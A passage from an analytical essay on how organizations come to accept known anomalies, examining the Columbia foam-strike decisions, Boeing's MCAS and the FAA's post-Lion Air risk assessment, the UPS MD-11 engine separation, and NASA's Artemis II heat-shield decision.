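- *No safety-of-flight issue*: a condition that NASA understood and that posed no threat to the crew or vehicle.

Foam loss did not fit any of them. The circumstances were certain to recur, since photographs showed foam coming off on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had pictures. Engineers also did not understand why it came off. They thought gas trapped in small voids expanded and popped the foam off, so they made vent holes to let the gas out. Tests after the accident indicated that two mechanisms long considered prime causes could not operate under launch conditions.

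Later reviewers still treated the labels as precedents, much as earlier ones had treated the O-ring erosion limit. Once a review had called a strike in-family, reviewers only had to compare similar strikes with it. By 1990 NASA was describing foam damage as a "turnaround" issue, meaning work for the technicians who prepared the orbiter for its next flight. In early 1992 it launched STS-45 before closing the foam anomaly from the previous flight, the first time it had done so.

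STS-45 returned with two gouges in an RCC panel on the right wing, the larger one nearly two inches long. NASA closed the anomaly as unexplained but "most likely orbital debris", although safety staff were still voicing concern two days before the next launch. Laboratory tests later found man-made metal in the panel, but nobody established where it came from. The gouges showed that something could hit a wing panel hard enough to damage it, though not that foam could break one. NASA therefore had a reason to investigate what else could damage a panel.

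The shuttle that flew STS-87 in November 1997 returned with 109 gouges more than an inch across, and NASA classified the damage as *out-of-family*, meaning outside its experience. Engineers traced the increase to a new chemical used to make the foam. Over the next nine missions they thinned the foam and added vent holes, and NASA then closed the anomaly because shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level", which was roughly the level before the increase. The engineers had correctly explained the increase, but because they treated the usual amount of shedding as the standard, they left the original problem unsolved.

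### Counting losses from the bipod ramp

The bipod ramps shed some of the largest pieces of foam. NASA's photographs show foam missing from the left ramp on seven flights, but never from the right ramp, which an oxygen line partly sheltered from the airflow. The record below comes from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board.

| Mission | Launch | Foam lost at the left ramp | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|---|
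| STS-7 | June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Closed the anomaly after repairing the tiles |
| STS-32R | January 1990 | Part of a 28-inch divot | Added vent holes to nearby foam |
| STS-50 | June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | One office accepted the risk; another saw no safety issue |
| STS-52 | October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Did not notice until 2003 |
| STS-62 | March 1994 | 3 by 1 inches | Did not notice until 2003 |
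| STS-112 | October 2002 | 12 by 5 by 4 inches | Ordered a study, due after the next launch |
| STS-107 | January 2003 | About 20 by 10 by 6 inches | Judged it a maintenance issue during the flight |

NASA missed two of these losses until the Board made it re-examine its pictures. It also had usable pictures of the left ramp for only 72 of 113 missions, and its managers in effect counted the other 41 as flights without a loss. Seven losses in 72 flights is a rate of about 10%, but in October 2002 the tank's managers cited three losses in more than 100 flights, or less than 3%.

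Five of the seven losses happened on Columbia, and the Board first suspected that NASA had overlooked a trend. It concluded that the cameras probably explained the pattern, because before 1986 only Columbia and Challenger had carried cameras that photographed the tank after separation. That explanation is reasonable but may be incomplete. Columbia made just over a third of the flights with usable pictures, so by chance it would have had five or more of the seven losses only about one time in twenty.

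### STS-112 and the decision to keep flying

A corner of the left foam ramp broke away 33 seconds after Atlantis lifted off on STS-112 on October 7, 2002. It hit the booster ring and left a hole about four inches wide and three inches deep in the ring's insulation. The engineers who reviewed launch photographs recommended declaring an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier ramp loss it knew about.

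The requirements panel, under program manager Ron Dittemore, decided not to classify the foam loss as an anomaly, which would have required an answer before the next launch. Instead, it assigned the tank project an "action", which could stay open while the shuttle flew, to find the cause and propose a fix by December 5. The next mission, STS-113, was due to launch on November 10. The deadline later slipped until after STS-107.

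The Board suggested that managers made the decision because they had become used to foam and were short of time. If STS-113 slipped beyond early December, the crew it was to bring home would exceed the 180-day limit for a stay on the space station. NASA had also committed to launching a station module called Node 2 on February 19, 2004, and headquarters had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. The Board had good evidence of schedule pressure from briefing charts and staff interviews, but senior managers denied that it was excessive. The Board inferred the link between that pressure and this decision, writing that the schedule "may have begun to influence" managers.

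At the October 31 review for STS-113, tank project manager Jerry Smelser presented the case for flying. He argued that foam had not caused "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights, that the ramp's design and manufacture had not changed, that experienced workers had made it, and that the probability of foam loss was "no higher/no lower than previous flights". His only evidence about what foam might do to a wing was the record of past landings. The Board found that the design had changed. It also pointed out that good workmanship did not reduce the chance of another foam loss, and that an unchanged probability meant foam was just as likely to come off as before.

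NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that the same area would not shed foam. It counted only flights after the 1992 loss on STS-50, which left out all three earlier losses that NASA knew about, and it assumed the right ramp was as likely to fail as the left. The office apparently reached 99% by counting one loss in 61 flights with two ramps each, or 1 in 122. Using only the left ramp and the flights with pictures would have given a figure closer to 90%.

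One senior official, NASA's head of safety Bryan O'Connor, questioned the claim that foam was not a safety-of-flight issue, and the meeting agreed to call it an accepted risk. This was a more honest label because it implied that foam could be dangerous, but NASA flew the same tank design anyway. No one updated the official hazard report on debris either. NASA had a process for revising such reports after a design change, but not after an anomaly.

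STS-113 launched at night and the cameras recorded nothing useful, so nobody knows whether its ramp stayed intact. The review documents for STS-107 did not cover the foam, because program rules required them to cover in-flight anomalies but not open actions. Linda Ham, who attended the October review and ran the management team for STS-107, reread Smelser's charts during that mission and wrote to Dittemore that the "rationale was lousy then and still is."

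### The Crater model

Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, foam from the left ramp hit its left wing. Engineers found the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. Over the weekend, Boeing analysts estimated that a piece about 20 inches long had hit the wing at roughly 750 feet per second and an angle of less than 20 degrees. The Board later called this estimate remarkably accurate.

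To predict the damage they used Crater, an equation that descended from a 1966 formula for the pits that tiny meteoroids make in spacecraft. It gives the depth *p* of the hole in a tile:

*p* = 0.0195 × *d* × (*L*/*d*)^0.45 × *F*^0.27 × (*V* − *V*₀)^(2/3) ÷ (*S*^(1/4) × *T*^(1/6))

Here *L*, *d* and *F* are the debris's length, diameter and density. *V* is its speed into the tile, and *V*₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. *S* and *T* are the tile's strength and density. For debris of a given shape, density and speed, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter.

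Engineers had fitted the equation to tests in which they fired pieces of up to 3 cubic inches at single tiles. It had no independent derivation to justify using it for larger pieces, and its validated range stopped at a diameter of 2 inches. The analysts entered a diameter of 6 inches. The speed and density were within the validated range, but the Board put the volume at about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times that of the largest test piece. On those figures, the foam weighed about 1.7 pounds and carried more than 12,000 foot-pounds of energy, about two million times what the heat shield was required to withstand. At a shallow angle, only a fraction of that energy would have gone into the wing.

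Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminum frame to the heat of re-entry. The engineers set the result aside for two reasons. They regarded Crater as conservative because it had predicted deeper holes than the debris made in the tests with small pieces. Crater also did not account for the dense layer at the bottom of each tile, which they expected to stop the foam.

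The argument about the dense layer had some physical basis, although nobody had tested it with large debris. The argument from conservatism was weaker, because a model that overstates the damage from a piece the size of a finger may understate the damage from one the size of a suitcase, and the tests could not show whether it did. The engineers also corrected the model in only one direction. A shallow predicted hole would have reassured them, and when the model predicted a deep one, they reduced the estimate until it was reassuring too. The analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here, but he did not consult the more experienced team in California that had just handed over the work.

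The engineers treated the wing's front edge in much the same way. A similar formula, based on tests with small cylinders of ice, predicted that debris would penetrate an RCC panel at angles above 15 degrees. In one of their scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees, but they judged that it would not get through because foam is less dense than ice. They did no further analysis of the panels and concentrated on the tiles.

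### Three requests for pictures

The engineers knew they were guessing about where the foam had struck, and they wanted the military to photograph Columbia in orbit. The Board counted three separate requests. Bob Page, who led the photo reviewers, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, on the second day of the flight. On the sixth day, a contractor's manager telephoned the head of shuttle systems integration. That same day, Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team assessing the debris, e-mailed his engineering managers to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

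Hale contacted the Defense Department the next morning, and it began looking for suitable equipment. Ham then asked several managers, but not the debris team, whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. All said no, and within 90 minutes NASA had withdrawn the request. The debris team's members wrongly took the cancellation as an answer to their own request, and they heard that they would need to show a "mandatory" need. When the Board asked them what that meant, most shrugged. They apparently had to show that the damage was dangerous before they could get the pictures they needed to assess it.

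Ham reportedly said there was no point in looking because nothing could be done about any damage. Nobody tested that belief during the flight. At the Board's request, NASA later studied whether it could have launched Atlantis to collect the crew or had the astronauts patch the wing. The Board thought such a plan might have brought them home. No one in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the pictures would be.

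Managers understood the physical question. When Ham asked on January 22 whether the low density of foam ruled out dangerous damage, one manager answered "NO" and listed the RCC panels among the critical areas. The program's trusted tile expert wrote that a large enough piece could destroy the orbiter, but he expected only a gouge like those on earlier flights. Nobody seems to have noticed that his expertise in tile did not extend to RCC.

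On January 24 the debris team presented its analysis to a room so full that people lined the hallway. An hour later a manager summarized it for Ham's team without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but said that the analysis showed no burn-through, and the discussion turned to whether the damage would delay the next flight. Before his summary, Ham's team had heard that flight controllers had told the crew there were "no concerns". The minutes did not mention the foam.

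Rocha had drafted an e-mail calling the refusal of pictures "bordering on irresponsible", but he did not send it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. By January 26 he had talked to Boeing's analysts and accepted their conclusion that there was no safety-of-flight issue. His colleagues agreed, although most of them still wanted pictures. They had no good basis for the conclusion, but managers had not forced it on them.

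The foam had breached the left wing near the lower half of its eighth RCC panel. On February 1, hot gas entered through the breach and melted the wing's aluminum structure from inside, and Columbia broke up 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board.

### Why the reforms after Challenger did not prevent it

Sally Ride, who served on both accident investigations, said she heard "echoes" of Challenger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the part of its report on organizational causes, develops her remark into a detailed comparison. In both cases, a first decision to tolerate damage set the precedent. The last people to raise a concern then had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, after earlier reviews had repeatedly approved the judgment that it was safe.

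After the loss of Challenger in 1986, NASA spent 32 months redesigning the booster joint and requalifying the boosters before flying again. It also moved control of the shuttle program to headquarters and created a new safety office there. But the office did not get the direct authority over all safety work that the Rogers Commission had recommended, and each space center kept its own safety staff. Budget pressure then eroded much of what the other changes had achieved. In the decade before the Columbia accident, the shuttle program lost 40% of its purchasing power. NASA cut safety staff and transferred more work to contractors, leaving fewer people to check that work.

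Some reforms contributed to the problem. NASA introduced the "in-family" category after Challenger to draw more attention to new and serious problems, but familiar ones got less as a result. The Board argued that the number of changes also persuaded people that the system was now safe. The 87 missions without a major accident seemed to confirm it. In 2001 a senior official told Congress that NASA had reduced the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. NASA still had no systematic procedure for spotting trends in its anomalies, the one reform that might have drawn attention to the ramp.

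The Board called the two histories of engineering decisions identical, which overstates its case. It had consulted Vaughan and described both histories in her terms, so the resemblance does not independently confirm her theory. Its own evidence also contains important differences. NASA had expected to replace tiles from the start and had budgeted for it, so foam damage could be handled as routine maintenance, while O-ring erosion had no existing routine. The Challenger decision involved 34 people and was made in one evening before a launch. The Columbia engineers had two weeks and hundreds of e-mails, but no forum in which anyone had to answer them.

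NASA's engineers also understood foam loss less well than Thiokol's engineers understood the O-ring problem. Thiokol had a tested explanation for how gas reached the O-rings, and by 1985 its staff were writing alarmed memos about them. The Board found no similar record of growing concern about foam. NASA's engineers had the wrong explanation for why it came off and almost no data on what a large piece would do to a wing, and few of them seem to have been worried before January 2003. Better protection for dissenters might have helped Boisjoly in 1986, and it could have helped Rocha get his pictures. It would have done little in the years before Columbia's last flight, when hardly anyone was dissenting and the missing information could only have come from tests.

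## Accident records: MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike NASA, which had never tested what a large piece of foam could do to a shuttle's wing, Boeing had a test result that bore directly on the main safety assumption behind its 737 MAX airliner, and it kept the assumption anyway. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led software called the *Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System* (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies airliners, had relied on pilots to stop the software from doing this.

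The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives a detailed account of what Boeing and the FAA knew. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting an estimated 600,000 pages of records and holding two dozen interviews. The report is harsh on both organizations, but it quotes many of the internal messages behind its conclusions, so readers can often judge for themselves.

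### How MCAS worked

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017 as a new version of the 737, a design that dated from the 1960s. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too steep, the wing stalls, or loses lift. Boeing added MCAS so that the MAX would feel like the older 737 to pilots. The two versions had to stay alike to meet a key goal of the program, which was to spare airlines the cost of simulator training.

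When the measured angle passed a threshold that varied with speed and altitude, MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. Each movement lasted up to 10 seconds. Pilots could stop and reverse it with their electric trim switches, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. To end the cycle, they had to cut power to the stabilizer motor with two separate switches. That step came from an existing checklist for a *runaway stabilizer*, one that moves without a command from the pilots.

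The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one. In June 2016 a Boeing employee with authority to act for the FAA asked what would happen if that reading was wrong. A colleague assured him that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it had no such protection against the failures that later caused the crashes.

During flight tests, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the stabilizer further. Its engineers had already finished their study of single and multiple failures, and they did not repeat it, having decided that this was unnecessary. They had also identified a false sensor reading as a possible failure but left it out of that study as a matter of "engineering judgment". In a presentation to the FAA on December 17, 2018, seven weeks after the first crash, Boeing acknowledged that its table of possible failures still listed the preliminary limits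 on the system's authority.

The presentation also included a judgment by Boeing's engineers that several false activations in a row were no worse than one. This is true if the pilots fully undo each movement before the next one begins, but if they undo only part of it, the errors add up. For example, if MCAS moves the stabilizer by 2 units each time and the crew reverses 1.5, the stabilizer is 3 units out of position after six cycles, compared with 2 after a single activation.

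Boeing had some warning of this. Also in June 2016, one of its engineers asked whether it was a safety problem that a pilot had struggled to counter repeated MCAS activations on a test flight. A colleague thought not, except that a pilot who fought MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning a badly wrong stabilizer setting, as later happened in the first crash.

### Four seconds

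Engineers classify possible failures by their consequences, and more severe failures must be rarer. The usual limit for a failure that would destroy the aircraft is about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. No single sensor on the outside of an airliner is that reliable. MCAS could therefore depend on one sensor only if a false activation was less than catastrophic, which depended on how pilots would respond.

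Boeing and the FAA assumed that pilots would notice a false MCAS activation within one second and respond within another three. These figures came from general FAA guidance, not from trials with MCAS. If crews reliably reacted that fast, the fault was manageable.

In late 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a flight simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted the event in at least six internal documents on the system's requirements between 2015 and 2018, including one written after the FAA certified the aircraft. Boeing told the House committee it could find no record of sharing the result with the FAA.

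Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer for most of its development, said he learned of the test only while preparing for his interview with the House committee in May 2020. He added that he had always known a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene. As the committee pointed out, his answer missed the test's significance. Everyone agreed that pilots had to intervene, but the test was evidence that a skilled pilot might not do so in time.

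One slow response can't establish how often crews would fail, and the pilot may have had a bad day. But he was a trained test pilot, and airline crews were unlikely to do better on average. The sensible next step was to repeat the exercise with a range of airline pilots and count the failures. At a hearing in December 2019, Representative Frederica Wilson cited the Indonesian investigation of the first crash, which found that Boeing's validation tests had never simulated a false high sensor reading that triggered MCAS (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020).

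This omission mattered because a bad sensor that triggered MCAS could also set off the *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not accounted for the confusion these warnings could cause when it assumed pilots would respond in four seconds. A 2016 University of North Dakota dissertation had found that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a startling event.

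### The Lion Air crash and the directive

On October 28, 2018, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew recovered and landed. The next day, another crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft, operating as flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times while they tried to counter it, and 13 minutes after takeoff the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The flight manual didn't mention MCAS to either crew, because the FAA had approved Boeing's 2016 request to remove the references.

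The near miss on October 28 supported opposite conclusions about the aircraft's safety. A crew that had never heard of MCAS had saved the aircraft, as the safety analysis predicted. But a single bad sensor had endangered an airliner full of passengers, and the outcome had depended on the people in the cockpit. After the crash the next day, the known record showed that one crew had recovered and one had not.

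On November 6, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin telling pilots that a faulty angle-of-attack reading could cause the stabilizer to move. Boeing listed nine possible signs and directed pilots to the existing runaway-stabilizer checklist. The FAA made similar instructions compulsory in an emergency directive on November 7. The agency acknowledged there that the condition could lead to "possible impact with terrain", but neither document mentioned MCAS.

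The FAA had named MCAS in a draft of the directive and then removed it. Stephen Dickson, who became the agency's head in 2019, explained that the name might have confused pilots in an emergency because it was not in their documents. The FAA thought it more important for pilots to recognize a runaway stabilizer than to diagnose its cause. That is reasonable when all the causes look alike from the cockpit, but Mica Endsley, a human-factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the signs of an MCAS failure differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway. She added that the long list in the directive did not help pilots tell them apart. The directive also required no training on MCAS.

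Boeing described MCAS to its customers on November 10, after many had asked for information. On November 27 Boeing officials met the union that represents American Airlines' pilots. They expected a software fix in perhaps six weeks and insisted that the checklist worked regardless of what had moved the stabilizer. One union official replied that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane".

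### The risk assessment of December 3

Six days later, FAA staff estimated how many accidents the problem would cause if nobody changed the software. They used the agency's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, usually called TARAM. In simplified form, the calculation is a product of three factors:

*N* = *E* × *r* × *p*

*N* is the expected number of accidents, and *E* is the exposure, or how much the fleet will fly. *r* is the rate of the triggering failure, here a false sensor reading that sets off MCAS, and *p* is the probability that the crew then fails to recover.

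The staff assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, a lifetime of 30 years and a value of 1 in 100 for *p*. They estimated slightly more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths, or about one crash every two years. The estimate already allowed for the November directive. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said the 1-in-100 assumption meant that 99 of every 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly within 10 seconds, amid all the alarms.

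Dividing 15 accidents by a crew failure rate of 1 in 100 shows that the FAA was in effect expecting about 1,500 false activations over the life of the fleet. The first two factors do not depend on assumptions about pilots, so the number of accidents is proportional to *p*. If 1 crew in 10 fails instead of 1 in 100, the expected accidents rise from 15 to 150 and the deaths rise to about 29,000.

Dickson said that the FAA ran the assessment to help decide how quickly Boeing should have to fix MCAS, according to FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet. The FAA expected the fix by July 2019, so the risk that mattered for its decision was the risk of another crash before then, rather than over 30 years. That risk can be estimated roughly from the same figures. The last column below assumes that each of the 4,800 aircraft would fly for 30 years, that failures are evenly spread, and that an average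 of 400 aircraft would be in service for the eight months until the fix.

| Crews that fail to recover | Fatal accidents over the fleet's life | Average frequency | Chance of a crash before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | One every two years | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | Five a year | 24% |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 25 a year | 75% |

On the FAA's assumption, a regulator could argue for letting the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. A 3% chance of losing an airliner is still high for aviation. DeFazio objected that it broke the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and the FAA's estimate was indeed about 35 times that limit, if each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year. But the limit applies to new designs, and regulators routinely accept more risk for a short time while a manufacturer repairs a known defect. At 1 failure in 10, the argument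 no longer holds, because few people would accept a one-in-four chance of another crash by the summer.

The decision therefore depended on a number that nobody had measured. The FAA later told the committee that the response times it used in certification came from industry-wide assumptions, which did not account for the full range of pilot experience worldwide. The 2012 simulator test and the Lion Air crash both suggested that 1 in 100 was too low. But the Lion Air pilots had flown without the directive, so their failure was an imperfect guide to how crews would perform after reading it.

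Later events suggest that the FAA underestimated the chance that a false MCAS activation would cause a crash. From the MAX's entry into service in May 2017 to the second crash, the fleet flew for roughly 280 aircraft-years, assuming that it grew steadily between deliveries. The FAA's figures imply one false activation for every 96 aircraft-years, or about three in that period, and the accident record contains three. The match is partly luck, since two of them occurred on the same aircraft, and the FAA may have used the Lion Air failure to set the rate. Still, its estimate of how often MCAS would misfire was about right. For three activations, its figures imply 0.03 crashes, but two aircraft crashed.

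### The FAA's defense and the second crash

The FAA's Corrective Action Review Board, which examines safety problems in aircraft already in service, considered the assessment on December 11. It judged the directive and Boeing's bulletin sufficient until the new software was ready. Boeing later told FlightGlobal that its analysis had been consistent with the FAA's. Their agreement is less reassuring because there is no sign that either independently tested the crew-response assumption.

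Dickson told the hearing that the FAA had not really known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it let the aircraft keep flying. But the agency later said in written answers that it had known after the accident that a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down, and that it had decided to require a design change when it issued the directive. The written version is more credible, because the directive describes the failure. It is also a better defense, because it shows that the FAA had identified the mechanism within nine days, told pilots what to do and required a permanent fix, which is more than NASA did about foam in the 17 years after Challenger.

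Ali Bahrami, the FAA's associate administrator for aviation safety, told the committee's staff that pilots are part of the system and that designers rely on them to do certain things. That is true of every airliner, but it doesn't show how often pilots will succeed at a particular task. Bahrami said he was not familiar with the details of the December assessment. The FAA declined to tell the committee which of its senior officials had known of it, so the estimate may have risen only about as far as the O-ring warnings did before Challenger.

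Boeing's confidence changed little over the winter. On January 30, 2019, it proposed the lowest level of pilot training for the revised MCAS, which consisted of written material. It said that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manual were still valid, and that the system did not affect "pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". Two weeks later, FAA officials told DeFazio and a colleague that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off".

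The FAA official in charge of the training review agreed on March 1 to evaluate Boeing's proposal, but warned that MCAS might not qualify for the proposed level of training, which is meant for changes that stay safe even if a pilot forgets having read about them.

On March 10, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft since the Lion Air crash, bringing the total to 387. The FAA completed another risk assessment on March 12 and grounded the MAX the next day.

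Congress then ordered an outside review of the FAA's method. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) notes that the FAA uses the method both to decide whether an aircraft is unsafe and to choose what to do about it. According to FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*, the reviewers made 13 recommendations and criticized the scarcity of public guidance, which consisted of a single handbook. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* points out that the method's very precise results depend on subjective judgments.

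The arithmetic of the MAX assessment supports the criticism about precision. An estimate made by multiplying factors is no more certain than the least certain of them. If the crew's failure rate could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the assessment should have given a range of 15 to 150 accidents. From a range that wide, the review board could at least have seen which number to check. Even with better guidance, finding that number would have required testing airline crews in a simulator.

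### Normalization or concealment?

The MAX case is a debatable example of normalization of deviance. The months after the Lion Air crash fit Vaughan's definition poorly, because the definition requires that the deviation has not yet led to disaster. Boeing and the FAA had also agreed to change the design, which people don't do with a condition they regard as normal. Only 19 weeks passed between the crashes, whereas NASA's decisions about O-rings and foam went on for years.

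Investigators also found a good deal of concealment at Boeing. Vaughan had ruled out concealment as the main explanation for Challenger, and the O-ring damage was common knowledge at NASA. Boeing kept MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and one of its employees boasted of "Jedi mind-tricking" foreign regulators into accepting this, according to DeFazio's opening statement in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's hearing record. Boeing also learned in August 2017 that the alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors was not working on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. It planned to fix the alert in 2020 and told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

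Commercial pressure is also part of the explanation. If Boeing had conceded that ordinary crews needed more than four seconds, it might have had to redesign MCAS, add the simulator training it had promised customers they would not need, or both. The committee has strong evidence that Boeing wanted to avoid the training, but only circumstantial evidence that this goal caused engineers to dismiss a particular test result. The goal would still help explain why nobody asked for more tests.

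Boeing's engineers would hardly have copied the 2012 result into six documents over three years if they had thought it was damning and wanted to bury it. Concealment therefore does not explain how they treated the result among themselves. Perhaps they had read it so often that it no longer looked like a warning, or perhaps they carried the text from one revision to the next without thinking about it. Either would be closer to Vaughan's account than to a cover-up. Teal's ignorance of the test also resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA.

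Concealment also does not explain the FAA's decisions after October 2018, when the agency knew that MCAS relied on one sensor and that a crew had failed to control it. In December 2019, after both crashes, the committee's staff asked Bahrami whether what the FAA had learned after Lion Air raised serious red flags for him. He said it had not, because the design philosophy relied on pilots to intervene.

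The FAA might not have acted differently even if Boeing had shared the simulator result. When DeFazio asked the agency whether it had known of the 10-second response when it issued the directive, it avoided the question and said that a runaway stabilizer was a well-known event for which pilots had training, almost exactly as Teal had replied. The exchange suggests that disclosure would have helped only if someone at the FAA had been willing to treat the result as evidence about pilots. It is weak evidence about 2016, however, because an agency defending itself before Congress may answer differently from one that receives a test result during certification.

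The 737 MAX is therefore a clear case of discounting but a weak case of normalization. From 2012 to 2019, people at Boeing and later the FAA saw evidence that crews might not respond in time, and each time they assumed crews would. The case lacks a series of official reviews like those in which NASA's engineers examined the damage, raised the limit and signed off on it. Boeing kept its four-second limit unchanged and did not check whether pilots could meet it.

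### UPS flight 2976

A more recent accident resembles the O-ring history more closely. On November 4, 2025, the left engine of UPS flight 2976, a Boeing MD-11 cargo plane, tore away during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky, and the crash killed 15 people. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* describes fatigue cracks in the steel ring of a bearing that helped hold the engine to the wing. In 2011 Boeing had told airlines of four earlier failures of such rings and had judged that they did not endanger a flight. Investigators have found ten earlier incidents, the first known failure dating from 2002, according to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026), which covered the NTSB's hearing in May 2026. In 2007 mechanics had found a broken ring and a crack in one of the two *lugs*, the metal loops around the bearing. Boeing's review board called this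 "not a safety issue" because it judged that the crack would hardly grow and that one lug would hold if the other failed. When a UPS aircraft later had a bearing failure, Boeing treated it as an extension of the 2007 case. Boeing's letters to airlines did not mention damage to the lugs, and UPS decided after reading them that it did not need to act. Both lugs broke in the 2025 accident. Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*, reports that Boeing and FAA officials have since acknowledged that they misunderstood the risk. Boeing's reliance on an untested backup and its use of an earlier judgment for a new failure both recall Thiokol and Marshall. The comparison remains provisional because Boeing knew of only seven of the ten incidents and no longer has its analysis of the first, and because the NTSB has not yet issued its final report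 on the cause.

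## Experiments and statistical studies of how people treat near misses

Investigators reconstructed the decisions behind Challenger, Columbia and the 737 MAX because people had died. Accident records can show how people come to accept an anomaly, but not how often accepting one leads to harm. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) concede this about their own cases in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They chose their three cases, which include Challenger and the 737 MAX, because the records were unusually complete.

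Suppose engineers in some industry accept 1,000 anomalies, and 10 later cause accidents. An investigator who studies those accidents will find an accepted anomaly behind each one. Yet only 1 in 100 accepted anomalies led to an accident, and the other 990 do not appear in the accident files. To learn whether accepting anomalies was dangerous, the investigator would also need to know how often accidents happened when engineers stopped to fix the problem instead.

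Hindsight makes this worse because investigators know which part failed and can go straight to its file. The warnings therefore look clearer in their report than they did at the time, among thousands of memos about parts that turned out to be fine.

One way around these problems is to study an accepted anomaly that did not end in disaster.

### The Artemis II heat shield

In 2022 NASA's Artemis I mission sent an uncrewed Orion capsule around the Moon. The capsule's heat shield was made of blocks of Avcoat, a material designed to char and wear away evenly during re-entry, but charred chunks broke off in more than 100 places. *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), a report by the agency's inspector general, also described unexpected melting in the bolts that had joined the capsule to its service module. The inspector general warned that if the heat-shield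 problem happened again, it "could lead to the loss of the vehicle or crew", as quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *NASA's Orion Capsule Heat Shield Wore Away in More Than 100 Places*.

NASA had already attached a shield of the same design to the capsule for Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts. Replacing it would have delayed a mission that was years behind schedule. NASA decided to keep the shield and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere.

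NASA based the decision on an explanation of what had gone wrong. On Artemis I, Orion dipped into the atmosphere, rose again, and then made its final descent. Between the two dips the heating eased, but the Avcoat stayed hot enough to produce gas. Most of the material was not permeable enough to let the gas out, so pressure built up and cracked it. Ground tests before the flight had not revealed the problem because they used much higher heating rates, which formed a porous char that vented the gas.

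After the flight, engineers ran 121 tests and reproduced the cracking at gentler heating rates. They also examined about 200 samples from the shield and found that its few permeable areas had not cracked. This comparison was close to a controlled experiment because both kinds of Avcoat had been through the same re-entry. An independent team reviewed the work for three months and agreed with NASA about the cause.

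None of the experts Wattles interviewed for CNN's *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home* (2026) disputed the explanation either, but they disagreed about whether NASA understood the problem well enough to predict what would happen on the next flight. About 6% of the Artemis I heat shield was permeable. NASA had made the Artemis II shield entirely impermeable before it knew that permeability mattered.

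NASA's engineers also relied on a computer model, the Crack Indication Tool, that could estimate when cracks would start but not how they would grow. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the independent review team, accepted this limitation because the model's predictions matched laboratory tests and it reproduced the conditions that led to cracking on Artemis I. Charles Camarda, another former astronaut and a heat-shield researcher, objected that crack growth was the actual failure, because that is how chunks come loose.

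Camarda's *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026) also objects that, according to NASA's own data, 40–45% of the medium and large chunks came off during the first dip, before the easing of heat that NASA blamed. He therefore expected the new path to do little good. He added that engineers had seen Avcoat crack and break off in a 2019 laboratory test and had dismissed it. When he raised this at a meeting in January 2026, he recalled, a senior NASA official replied, "Hindsight is 20/20." The unexplained crack deserved attention in 2019 whatever happened later, because engineers run such tests partly to find surprises. The official did have a point, since one odd test result is much easier to pick out after a shield has come back full of holes.

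Accounts of that meeting differ. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said he had called it to hear dissenting opinions. Camarda said that he was not allowed to present his case and that Isaacman opened the meeting by declaring the decision final. Olivas arrived with serious doubts, but the engineers' analysis convinced him.

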